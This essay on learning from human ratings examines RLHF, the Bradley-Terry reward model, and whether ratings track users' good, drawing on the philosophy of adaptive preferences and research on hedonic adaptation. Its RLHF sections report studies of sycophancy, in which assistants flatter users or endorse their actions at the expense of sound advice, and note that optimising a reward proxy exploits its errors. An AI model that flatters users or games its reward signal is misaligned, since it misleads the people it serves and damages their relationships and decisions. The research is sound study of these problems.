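# Adaptive preferences and the choice of feedback signal for learning from human ratings

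## Learning from ratings, and what a rating can report

Developers of conversational AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, train them partly on ratings. A rating is any evaluation a person gives of a system's output, whether a score, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two outputs. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a model of what people rate highly and then train the system to produce more of it. RLHF is useful because nobody has to define a good answer in advance, which matters for advice or tact, where no answer key exists.

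The method assumes that ratings track something worth pursuing. An old difficulty with this assumption is that people adjust to what they get. Someone who cannot have a thing may stop wanting it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Pleasure in a new circumstance tends to fade. A person's standard, the level of quality she treats as acceptable, can drift towards the quality she has been receiving. If raters adjust in these ways, their ratings may change while the outputs stay the same. Developers therefore choose, deliberately or not, which human signal a system should learn from, such as what people say about an output, how they feel, or what they would choose when informed and after reflection.

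### From ratings to a trained system

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model trained only to continue text. When Lambert prompts one such model with the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, it outputs the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and stray web-page text. Developers train the model on example questions and answers so that it responds to what a user asks.

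Next, people compare possible replies to a range of prompts, and developers use the results to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the question-answering model with a small addition that lets it return a single number predicting how well people would rate a reply to a given prompt. In the last step, the system generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

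In this last step, the system is trained to produce replies that a reward model predicts raters would prefer, so no rater needs to look at them. Lambert calls the predicted reward a proxy at best. Optimising too hard for a proxy exploits its errors, so developers commonly penalise the system for moving too far from its starting point. That penalty limits the damage when the reward model predicts ratings badly. It helps much less when the ratings themselves are a poor guide, because even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce their faults.

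### Scores and comparisons

An absolute rating is a score or a thumbs up or down given to a single output, such as four out of five for a sentence about Paris. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Lambert reports in the course slides *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps scores as secondary data. Some comparison forms also ask how much better one reply is. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these graded answers to a winner and a loser before training.

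Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are nonetheless widespread in consumer products, where users rate one reply at a time. Some methods train directly on these binary labels. Developers can also convert scores into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one to the same prompt.

When ratings are converted into preferences, the result appears to depend on whether annotators rated the replies together or separately. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a test in which annotators scored two replies side by side, each from 1 to 7. The researchers compared which reply scored higher with the scores annotators had given the same replies one at a time. The two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, though this figure overstates how often the order reversed if ties count as disagreements. The researchers' explanation is that people attend to different qualities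 when they see two replies together.

A comparison is also inherently limited because, as Lambert notes, the winning reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn comparisons into numbers, most reward models rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

Here A and B are two replies to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The replies' scores, u_A and u_B, are unobserved, so the reward model has to estimate them. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give P = σ(0) = 0.5.

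Suppose u_A = 2 and u_B = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick A. Conversely, if 73 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting scores are about one unit apart.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is −ln σ(u_chosen − u_rejected), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when she picked B, so choices that contradict the current scores change them most.

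The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, and so do −5 and −6. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and no score at which a reply starts to be acceptable.

### Other routes from ratings to behaviour

Developers do not always fit a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without reinforcement learning. This method has fewer steps but uses the same comparisons, so any flaws in them remain in the training data.

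Much of the feedback in current training no longer comes from people. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, a language model criticises and revises replies according to written principles, and a model also uses a principle to pick the better of two replies. More recently, developers have added rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a model uses to grade replies. According to Lambert, the amounts of human and model-generated feedback used in the latest systems are not public. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study whose lead author works at Anthropic, still describes human feedback as central to this stage of training. Written principles offer one way to avoid relying on users' momentary reactions, but somebody has to decide what the principles should favour, which raises the same question about which human signal counts.

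### The angry message

The candidate signals can differ for the same reply. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister, typed an angry message, and asked an assistant whether to send it. The assistant could give a supportive reply, which tells her that her anger is justified and that she should send the message, or a cautious one, which acknowledges her anger and suggests that she wait until the next day. She receives the supportive reply, likes it, presses thumbs-up, sends the message and feels better for an hour. A week later the sisters are not speaking, and she wishes the assistant had advised her to wait.

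Stated satisfaction is how good a person says an output or experience was, judged against her standard. Approval is stated satisfaction given at or near the moment of use, as with a thumbs-up. The supportive reply ranks first on approval.

Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given time. It is a state rather than a judgment, and it lasts for some time, which is why economists distinguish experienced utility, the feeling as it happens, from remembered utility, the later impression of it. The supportive reply also ranks first on affect over the first hour. It probably does not over the whole week, because one hour of relief would have to outweigh several days of a family quarrel.

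Considered preference is what a person would choose when informed and after reflection, which is close to what welfare economists call informed preference. The cautious reply ranks first on this signal. The user's regret is good evidence of that, but it also reflects her knowledge of how the sister reacted. If the sister had apologised, the user might have been glad she sent the message. Her considered preference is instead what she would have chosen that evening with a calm head and a fair idea of the likely consequences.

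With only two replies to rank, two of the three signals must agree. Here approval and short-run affect agree, but they could have differed. The cautious reply might have left her irritable for the evening and still earned five out of five because she recognised it as sound advice.

Observed choice, unlike these signals, is what a person does, such as opening the same assistant again the next evening, and it can follow from any of the signals or from habit. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants hold short conversations with three unlabelled assistants and then pick the one they would most want to continue talking to. One assistant affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming assistant was picked by 54.6% of participants. They were more likely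 to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging one more often cited objective advice. A log of continued use would show that more people chose the affirming assistant, but not why.

### How realistic the case is

The supportive reply is an instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one of their experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers set the model to endorse the user's actions, at rates comparable to commercial systems, for some participants but not for others. People who talked to the endorsing model rated its responses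 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds less willingness to repair. Neither version measures considered preference. Willingness to repair is a sensible stand-in, but some participants may have had good reason not to apologise, and the researchers did not later ask whether anyone had changed their mind.

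Some users do report regret in real use. Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Some users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, then returned to the conversation to say they regretted it. One recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". The classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, because the method catches regret only when the user reports it in the same conversation, and the user in the angry-message case would more likely have closed the window.

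In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the same researchers looked for exchanges with a marked potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave those exchanges a thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. This finding is a correlation and concerns potential rather than actual harm, but it is what one would expect if approval and considered preference sometimes conflict.

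### A high rating and a low standard

Choosing the right signal and when to read it is difficult even when the user's standard is fixed. A further problem arises when that standard changes. A thumbs-up means that a reply met the user's standard, but it doesn't indicate how high that standard is. A user who has only ever received careless advice may be delighted by a mediocre reply, while one used to excellent advice may give the same reply a thumbs-down. A developer cannot tell from the rating alone whether the reply was good or the user's standard was low.

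People's standards can rise as well as fall, and the clearest recent evidence is of a rise. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to three weeks of conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Participants with the affirming assistant ended up less satisfied with their dealings with real people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend measurably less time with others. The gap between how well they felt other people understood them and how well they felt the assistant did was also smaller, at 0.13 points against 0.56 in the neutral group. This difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

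The researchers think that effortless understanding makes people expect more of friends and family. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Another possible explanation is that a flattering assistant turns people against those they have quarrelled with. The researchers tested this in a further study of 1,099 people and found no increase in how much people blamed the other person after a single conversation, though three weeks of such conversations might have a different effect.

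Affect and considered preferences can also adapt to what people are used to. The relief a user feels after a supportive reply may not last as long once such replies are routine. Reflection won't necessarily prevent considered preferences from adapting, because people reflect with the expectations they already have. A user who has received only agreement for years may not think to want anything else.

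Reinforcement learning was not designed for preferences that change. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace its mathematics to control problems, in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. They point out that human preferences drift with experience. A developer who trains on last year's ratings is therefore training on the standards raters had then, and the data don't record what those standards were.

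## Adaptive preferences: wanting less because less is available

In a well-known fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes*. He had published much of the argument a year earlier in the essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (Elster, 1982).

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most total welfare. Many modern versions measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce welfare, since he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

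Ratings have the same problem, because a user won't rate an assistant lower for leaving out something she no longer wants. But people also stop wanting things for good reasons.

### The fox, the Stoic and the farm labourer

In Elster's account, wanting many things that one cannot have is painful, and a causal process, rather than a decision by the fox, relieves the tension by reducing the want. Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fable does not quite fit this account. Its fox mistakenly believes that ripe grapes are sour, while Elster is interested in a fox who stops wanting them without being mistaken about anything.

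Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning, which Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended. In character planning, a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. He gives the example of someone who misses a promotion. If she decides the top job was never worth having, her preference has adapted. If she rearranges her life to enjoy the free time her present job allows, she is planning her character. She might also tell herself that her superiors fear her ability. That is wishful thinking about the facts, and it doesn't change what she wants.

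Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she cannot have, while character planning is meant to raise her opinion of what she does have. Adaptation also often goes too far, leaving her wanting less than she could get, whereas in character planning she can stop when her wants fit her situation.

Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from preferences learned through experience. In an example he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a farm labourer doesn't want to move to the city, moves anyway, and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may only have got used to it. Elster's test is to send him back. If he learned something, the move back alone should not undo his new preference, but if he only got used to the city, he will probably get used to the countryside again. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addict's preferences may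 also be irreversible and people can sometimes lose a preference they acquired by learning.

He proposes two more tests. Under the first, if a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, then necessity did not shape her want, although something else may have distorted it. The second, which he offers tentatively, compares her rankings before and after her options change. If she is autonomous, meaning roughly that her wants are her own, and she strictly preferred x to y before the change, she should not strictly prefer y to x after it. When the fox gives up on grapes, he may stop caring which grapes are best. But if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to prefer strawberries.

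Elster lists ways in which wants can fail to be autonomous, and these tests help to rule out one of them. He does not claim to have a full definition of an autonomous want.

### Contentment under deprivation

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to think about poverty and oppression. Both developed the capability approach, which assesses how well people live by what they can do and be, such as being well fed or educated. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter may still rank high on happiness or desire-fulfilment if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Measuring only his satisfaction would reveal little wrong. Nussbaum applies the term to people who do not want items on her list of important capabilities because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has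 deformed their preferences.

Sen and Nussbaum are concerned with what the person lacks as well as how her preference changed. Elster's definition covers only the change, so it would include a rich man who stops wanting a yacht because he can't quite afford it. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks a definition has to refer to the person's good. She defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that did not support such flourishing, and that we think she would not have formed in better conditions. The last part requires guessing what the person would have wanted in a life she never had, which is one reason people disagree about particular cases.

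It is unclear how common such preferences are. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's work on the 1970 British Cohort Study, a long-running survey of people born that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but a teenager from a poor family might also leave school despite wanting to stay, because they feel obliged to earn money. David Clark, writing about development studies, concluded that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support and is hard to interpret.

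### The argument against satisfaction as welfare

The argument has four steps.

1. A person's welfare is the satisfaction of her actual preferences.
2. Deprivation can shrink a person's preferences until very little satisfies them.
3. So a deprived person can count as well off.
4. But she is not well off.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 but contradicts step 4, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 4 is false. Sen and Nussbaum reject step 1.

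Step 1 uses "satisfaction" in a technical sense. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a person's preference that p as satisfied if and only if p is the case. She need not feel anything or even know about it. If a mother wants her son to be safe abroad, her preference is satisfied if he is safe, whether or not he phones to tell her. Step 1 is therefore not about contentment, although a parallel argument works against theories that equate welfare with feeling happy, because deprived people can adapt their feelings too.

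Many defenders of step 1 replace actual preferences with informed ones. Elster agrees that this deals with learning. If the labourer has learned from trying both the farm and the city, his later preference deserves more weight. But it doesn't deal with habituation. If he always comes to prefer wherever he lives, we can't tell from his experience of both places which is better for him. In the extreme case Holton describes, people adapt to anything, so every policy satisfies them and step 1 gives no reason to choose one over another.

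One might instead compare how satisfied people are in each situation, using the preferences they have there. Elster tests this idea on Britain's Industrial Revolution, imagining that industry raised people's incomes but raised their wants even faster. The figures below are invented to follow his assumptions.

| Total satisfaction, judged by | Before industry | With industry | With more industry |
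|---|---|---|---|
| the wants people had before industry | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| the wants people had after it arrived | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Before industry arrives, people prefer the society they have. Afterwards they wouldn't go back, and they want still more industry. A utilitarian who uses only preference rankings can't choose between the two societies, because the rankings from before and after conflict. One who can add up satisfaction will conclude that industry was a mistake, because people's satisfaction was 10 in the old society and is 7 in the new one. Elster thinks this is wrong, because people who are no longer resigned to what they have are more autonomous, and that can be worth some frustration. He concedes a gap in the argument, since the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations instead of larger wants, and a utilitarian could then discount it as irrational.

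*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that welfare economics can cope with changing preferences if, and only if, they are adaptive. In his model, a series of changes that people regard as improvements never leads back to where it began, so one can rank situations by whether such a series connects them. This does not hold for people who crave novelty. Elster illustrates this with a person who holds two goods and welcomes any change that gives him more of whichever he has less of. He goes from (1/2, 3/2) to (3/4, 1/2), then to (1/4, 3/4), then to (3/8, 1/4). He welcomes each change, although together they reduce his total from 2 to 0.625.

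Von Weizsäcker's result helps less with the fox because it assumes non-satiation, which in economics usually means that people always want more. The fox has stopped wanting grapes, so he would not see getting them as an improvement.

Step 2 is only the claim that deprivation can shrink preferences, so a single real case would be a problem for the theory, though recognising one is harder. A 1949 study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may have stopped wanting promotion, while those with better prospects had started to want it again. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotion had given soldiers excessive hopes. Both explanations predict the same complaints, so the complaints alone can't show which is right.

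The move to step 3 depends on how we count satisfaction. Suppose a woman has two weak preferences, both satisfied, and her neighbour has ten strong ones, seven of them satisfied. The woman does better if we count the share of preferences satisfied (100% against 70%), but the neighbour almost certainly does better if we count the total satisfaction. On a theory that counts totals, the woman therefore need not count as well off. But the theory still gives no reason to offer her anything she has stopped wanting, because satisfying a preference she doesn't have adds nothing to the total.

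Step 4 is much harder to deny when the person is starving than when she has missed a promotion. A defender of step 1 can also ask how anyone knows that she is badly off if her own preferences don't show it. Sen and Nussbaum answer by pointing to what she is unable to do. Elster cannot answer in quite that way. He accepts that someone released from adaptive preferences may gain autonomy and lose welfare, so his argument shows only that satisfaction isn't all that matters, which is weaker than step 4.

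Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. A woman who gave up on university at eighteen might have been right to see that as a loss then, but she might be right not to see it that way at fifty, when her life and values have grown out of what she did instead.

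### Whether adaptation is the fault

Much of Elster's account rests on the distinction between sour grapes and character planning, the subject of Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992). The distinction is not sharp. Someone who tells herself to get over a former partner has made a decision, but most of what follows happens without her choosing it. By 1983 Elster thought he had been too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own characters.

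Elster would reply that the two processes remain different even when they produce the same preference, and that we can tell them apart only by looking at the preference's history. This preserves the distinction but makes it hard to apply, because outsiders rarely see the history. According to a later proposal, adaptation undermines autonomy because it works covertly, so the person cannot know why her preference changed. This helps with the case of the former partner. If the woman can say how she came to stop wanting him and is glad of it, it matters little that she didn't plan every stage.

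Other philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as fully rational. A student who fails to get into medical school, trains as a nurse and comes to prefer nursing has not obviously made any mistake, even if she would never have considered nursing otherwise. On one version of this defence, the person's own appraisal separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones, so the nurse's preference is good if she thinks about it and stands by it.

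But her appraisal can adapt too. A woman whose family always told her that education was not for girls may think carefully about her lack of interest in school and approve of it. Her approval is worth more if she knows what school is like, just as the nurse presumably knows something about doctors' work.

Disability is a hard case for anyone inclined to discount people's contentment. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and later work, Barnes opposes explaining away disabled people's preferences as adaptive. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are. An observer who already believes that disability makes people worse off can attribute this to adaptation, but that explanation relies on the belief in dispute. Barnes (2016), answering two critics, adds that discussing a marginalised group raises distinctive problems of knowledge. The question of whether to discount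 contentment also arises in medicine, when patients adjust to illness.

Her opponents can accept much of this. They can believe people who say they value being disabled without accepting that disability leaves those people no worse off, because the second claim compares their lives with another kind of life. Someone disabled from birth has lived only one of the two, but so has an able-bodied observer who doubts what that person says.

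Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that criticisms of this kind confuse two uses of the term "adaptive preference". Calling a person's preference adaptive might mean that she judges her own life badly, or only that her preference is a poor guide to what others owe her. For example, a wheelchair user might lose interest in travelling by train because her station has no ramp. Her judgement may be sound, and she may have found better ways to spend her weekends, but her lack of interest is still a bad reason not to build the ramp.

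Khader worries that observers may see adaptation where none exists. They may mistake an external obstacle for a change in what someone wants. If the wheelchair user had stopped buying tickets but still longed to travel, for example, they might wrongly conclude that the desire had gone. They may also overlook a trade-off, since a mother who eats less to pay her son's school fees might want food as much as anyone. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class.

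These mistakes lead to the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own supposed good. If experts can declare poor women's preferences adaptive, they can ignore what those women say. Khader answers that a development worker who suspects adaptation should find out from the people concerned how the preference affects their basic flourishing and, if the suspicion holds up, look for a way forward with them. Elster describes another possibility, letting people try alternatives without committing themselves. He thinks this has a drawback, because someone who grew up spending every second year in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country but would have less character.

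Both approaches still let outsiders decide which preferences to question and which alternatives to offer, but that gives them much less power than refusing people what they ask for would.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, doubts that adaptation deserves so much attention. He leaves open whether the usual examples are bad, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Ordinary cases make this plausible. A boy who gives up hope of becoming an astronaut and grows up to love teaching has adapted his preferences, and nobody worries about that. A man who drinks himself to death with every other option open to him has a worrying preference that isn't adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), which takes up Dorsey's criticism, notes that philosophers have offered many competing explanations of what makes adaptive preferences problematic,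 without reaching consensus.

Dorsey seems right that a preference is not faulty just because it is adaptive. But even if adaptation did a user no harm, it can still make her approval a poor guide to whether an assistant provides enough help.

### Two users with the same rating

Suppose Nadia and Ruth use the same assistant, which answers without citing sources. Both give its answers a thumbs-up. Nadia asks about medicines. She used to request sources, but the assistant supplied dead links and articles that didn't support its claims, so she stopped requesting them and no longer misses them. Ruth asks for spreadsheet formulas. She also used to request sources, until she realised she could check a formula by running it.

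Their ratings are identical, and asking them to compare two answers might not help. If one answer has the usual bad sources and the other has no sources, both women would sensibly choose the one without them.

A developer should first check that Nadia's preference has changed. She may only have concluded, correctly, that asking this assistant for sources is pointless. If she looks up each medicine on another website afterwards, she still wants sources, and it would be wrong to call her preference adaptive. The developer can't see what she does elsewhere from the conversation log, but could ask her whether a reliable source would improve the answer.

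The log does contain some of the history that Elster considered necessary. Nadia's requests stop after a run of bad sources, whereas Ruth's stop after she reports in several messages that a formula worked. This difference is suggestive, though many users never report back. Elster's freedom test doesn't yet separate the two women, because the assistant offered neither of them good sources. If good sources had been available and Ruth had still chosen to do without them, that would have been good evidence that scarcity didn't shape her choice, but their absence doesn't prove that it did.

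The developer would learn the most by changing what is available. It could attach accurate sources to every answer for a month, tell both users that the sources have improved, and then let them switch the sources off. If Nadia opens the links and keeps them while Ruth turns them off, the two had different preferences even though they gave the same thumbs-up. Ruth would also now pass the freedom test. A month might be too short for Nadia, who has learned to distrust the links, and Ruth may click on a few out of curiosity.

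If the developer later withdrew the sources, Nadia's reaction would be further evidence about her preference. If she continues to miss them, the month has probably undone her earlier adaptation. If she soon stops caring again, her preference is changing with what is available, much as the labourer's would if he preferred whichever place he was in.

Questions about other topics could also help. If Ruth learned something specific about formulas, she should still want a source for the safe dose of a medicine. Nadia may have adapted so far that she now dismisses sources in general, including the leaflet in the packet. A user who can say when and why she would want a source is more likely to have learned than to have adapted.

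Whether either woman is right to do without sources is a separate question. Ruth may have tested her formulas only on easy cases, and the answers Nadia receives may happen to be accurate. Someone would have to check the answers to find out. If the assistant gets doses wrong, Nadia is in danger however she came to stop asking for sources, and the developer has good reason to provide them even though she never asked for them in her ratings. Letting her turn them off would answer most of the objection that this is paternalistic.

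## How feelings, aspirations and the use of rating scales adapt

Omar moves from a flat above a bar to one on a quiet street. Before the move he rated his housing 6 out of 10, and a month after it he gives the new flat a 9. Two years later the flat is just as quiet, but he rates it 6.

A man who once rated his quiet flat 9 may now rate it 6 for any of three reasons. He may have stopped noticing the quiet, so that it no longer gives him any pleasure. This is hedonic adaptation, and Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic adaptation* (1999) defines it as a weakening of the feelings that good or bad circumstances produce. Or he may enjoy the quiet as much as ever but have come to expect it, along with a balcony that the flat doesn't have. This is aspiration adaptation, in which his standard rises towards what he has been receiving. Or his feelings and his standard may be unchanged, but after visiting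 a colleague's house by the park he saves 9 for places like that and gives his own flat a 6. This is scale recalibration.

Omar still wants quiet, unlike Elster's fox, who stopped wanting the grapes. But it matters which process lowered his rating. If the feeling has faded, the move has done little for his mood. If his standard or his use of the scale has changed, he may be enjoying his home far more than when he lived above the bar, without his rating showing it.

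### Two treadmills

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the pursuit of happiness as a hedonic treadmill, on which people keep moving without getting anywhere. In *Objective happiness*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1999) distinguished two versions of this idea, the hedonic treadmill and the satisfaction treadmill. On the hedonic treadmill, pleasures fade, so people need new ones to feel as good as before. On the satisfaction treadmill, better circumstances do make people feel better, but they also need more pleasure to call themselves satisfied. Someone who starts earning enough to eat well might enjoy her dinners more for the rest of her life and still report the same satisfaction with them.

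In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, Kahneman (2008) recalls that the idea took shape in discussions with his wife, Anne Treisman. She was convinced that people are happier in California than in most other places, although Californians do not report being especially satisfied with their lives. She thought this was because they are used to a pleasant life and expect more from it. If she was right, a good measure of people's feelings should show benefits that do not appear in their answers about satisfaction.

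Californians might also use the scale differently from other Americans, which neither treadmill covers.

### How the neutral point moves

The treadmill idea goes back to a theory of perception that the psychologist Harry Helson published in the 1940s. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, illustrate it with lifting. Someone who has handled only light objects will find a medium-sized parcel heavy, while a furniture remover finds the same parcel light. Helson called the load that feels neither heavy nor light the adaptation level.

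In his theory, the adaptation level is a weighted geometric mean of everything the person has lifted so far. A geometric mean gives very large values less influence than an ordinary average does. For loads of 2 kg and 8 kg, the geometric mean is 4 kg and the ordinary average is 5 kg. Each new load counts, so a week of heavy lifting raises the neutral point and the parcel starts to feel light.

Brickman and Campbell applied this to pleasure. A salary above a person's neutral point pleases her, but it also raises the neutral point, until the salary seems ordinary. They thought people compare what they have with their own past, with other parts of their lives and, most powerfully, with what others have. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", since nearly everything later would be an improvement.

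Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory assumes instead that people judge a new experience by how close it comes to the best they have had and by how many earlier experiences it beats. Suppose five restaurant meals were worth 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 to someone, and a sixth is worth 2.6. On Helson's theory, with equal weights, the sixth meal is neutral, because 2.6 is the geometric mean of the other five. On Parducci's, it is poor by range, because it falls below the midpoint of 5.5, but good by frequency, because it beats three of the five earlier meals. The final judgement depends on how much each comparison counts, and if range counts for a lot, one superb meal can make ordinary ones seem poor for a long time.

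Psychologists also distinguish a shift in the neutral point from desensitisation. Living above the bar for years might have shifted Omar's neutral point, so that moderate noise seemed normal but a very loud night still bothered him more than a loud one. Or it might have dulled his reaction to all noise. A person whose neutral point has shifted can still say which of two flats he would rather live in, but a desensitised person may not care which.

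### Injuries, marriages and lost jobs

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, whom they found through the phone book. The winners were not significantly happier. The researchers also interviewed people with spinal-cord injuries, who rated themselves above the midpoint of the happiness scale. The researchers took this to mean that these people were less unhappy than one might expect.

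The psychologist Richard Lucas interprets the injury result less cheerfully in *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being* (2007). The injured people were above the midpoint, but they were more than three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) below the comparison group. The average person in the comparison group was therefore happier than about 78% of the injured. Most later studies of spinal-cord injury have found similarly large differences.

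The lottery result is weak for a different reason. The study had only 22 winners, too few to rule out a substantial gain in happiness. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, recalculated the result per $100,000 won. Scaled to the average prize of about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, their figures give an increase in happiness of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The winners could therefore have been somewhat less happy than their neighbours or much happier. Brickman and his colleagues also met everyone after the event, so they had no record of anyone's earlier happiness.

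Panel studies avoid this last problem because they question the same people year after year. Lucas and his colleagues used a German panel that followed almost 40,000 people for up to 21 years and a British one that followed more than 27,000 people for up to 14. When someone in a panel married or lost a job, the researchers already had that person's earlier answers.

The results depended heavily on the event. On average, people who married returned to their old level of life satisfaction within a couple of years. Widows and widowers took about seven years to come within 0.15 points of theirs. Divorce and unemployment appeared to change life satisfaction permanently. Among people who became severely disabled, life satisfaction fell by more than one standard deviation and did not recover.

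These averages hide large differences between people. After marriage the average change was close to zero on an eleven-point scale, but about 30% of people had lasting changes of between half a point and a point. Another 32% had larger changes, some becoming much more satisfied and others much less. People who went on to marry were already happier than average more than five years before the wedding. Surveys at a single point in time cannot show this, so the greater happiness of married people is often wrongly credited to marriage itself.

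People in the panels rated their life satisfaction, so when a rating returns to its old level, we can't tell whether the feeling faded, their standard changed or they began to use the scale differently. A lasting fall is easier to interpret, because any adaptation was too weak to reverse it.

*Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) proposes several revisions to the original theory to account for such findings. People have different baselines, most of them above neutral, and these can change. One person may have several, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. A developer correcting ratings for adaptation therefore could not assume that everyone adapts at the same speed, or that a person's mood and judgements adapt together.

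### Lottery winners years later

Lottery prizes are useful to researchers because chance decides who gets them. In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, comparing only people who had had the same chance of winning. In one lottery, they matched each winner of a large prize with four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win a large prize. Of the people they approached, 69% replied, and the 3,362 respondents had won $277 million in total. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, because people can answer differently when they know what a survey is about. In an experiment that Lucas describes, patients with Parkinson's disease reported lower life satisfaction when the instructions said the study was about Parkinson's.

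The researchers published their plan of analysis before they received any data. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, after tax.

| Outcome | Change per $100,000, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

The effect on overall life satisfaction is small, about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but $100,000 would buy an income of only about $6,000 a year for twenty years. This effect on life satisfaction is about as large as comparisons of richer and poorer Swedes suggest. The effects on happiness and mental health are only about a third as large as such comparisons suggest.

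The effect of winning on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least eleven years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations, somewhat larger than in the whole group. People who won early may differ from those who won late, since chance did not decide the year. The survey also missed the first five years after each draw, so if winners were briefly elated and then adapted by half, Lindqvist and colleagues would have measured only the remaining half. They can conclude only that adaptation was still incomplete more than ten years later.

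Satisfaction with finances declined in the years after the win. This would fit a rising standard, because someone who has been comfortable for fifteen years may need a larger bank balance to feel satisfied. But winners also spend their money gradually, so those who had won longer ago had less left.

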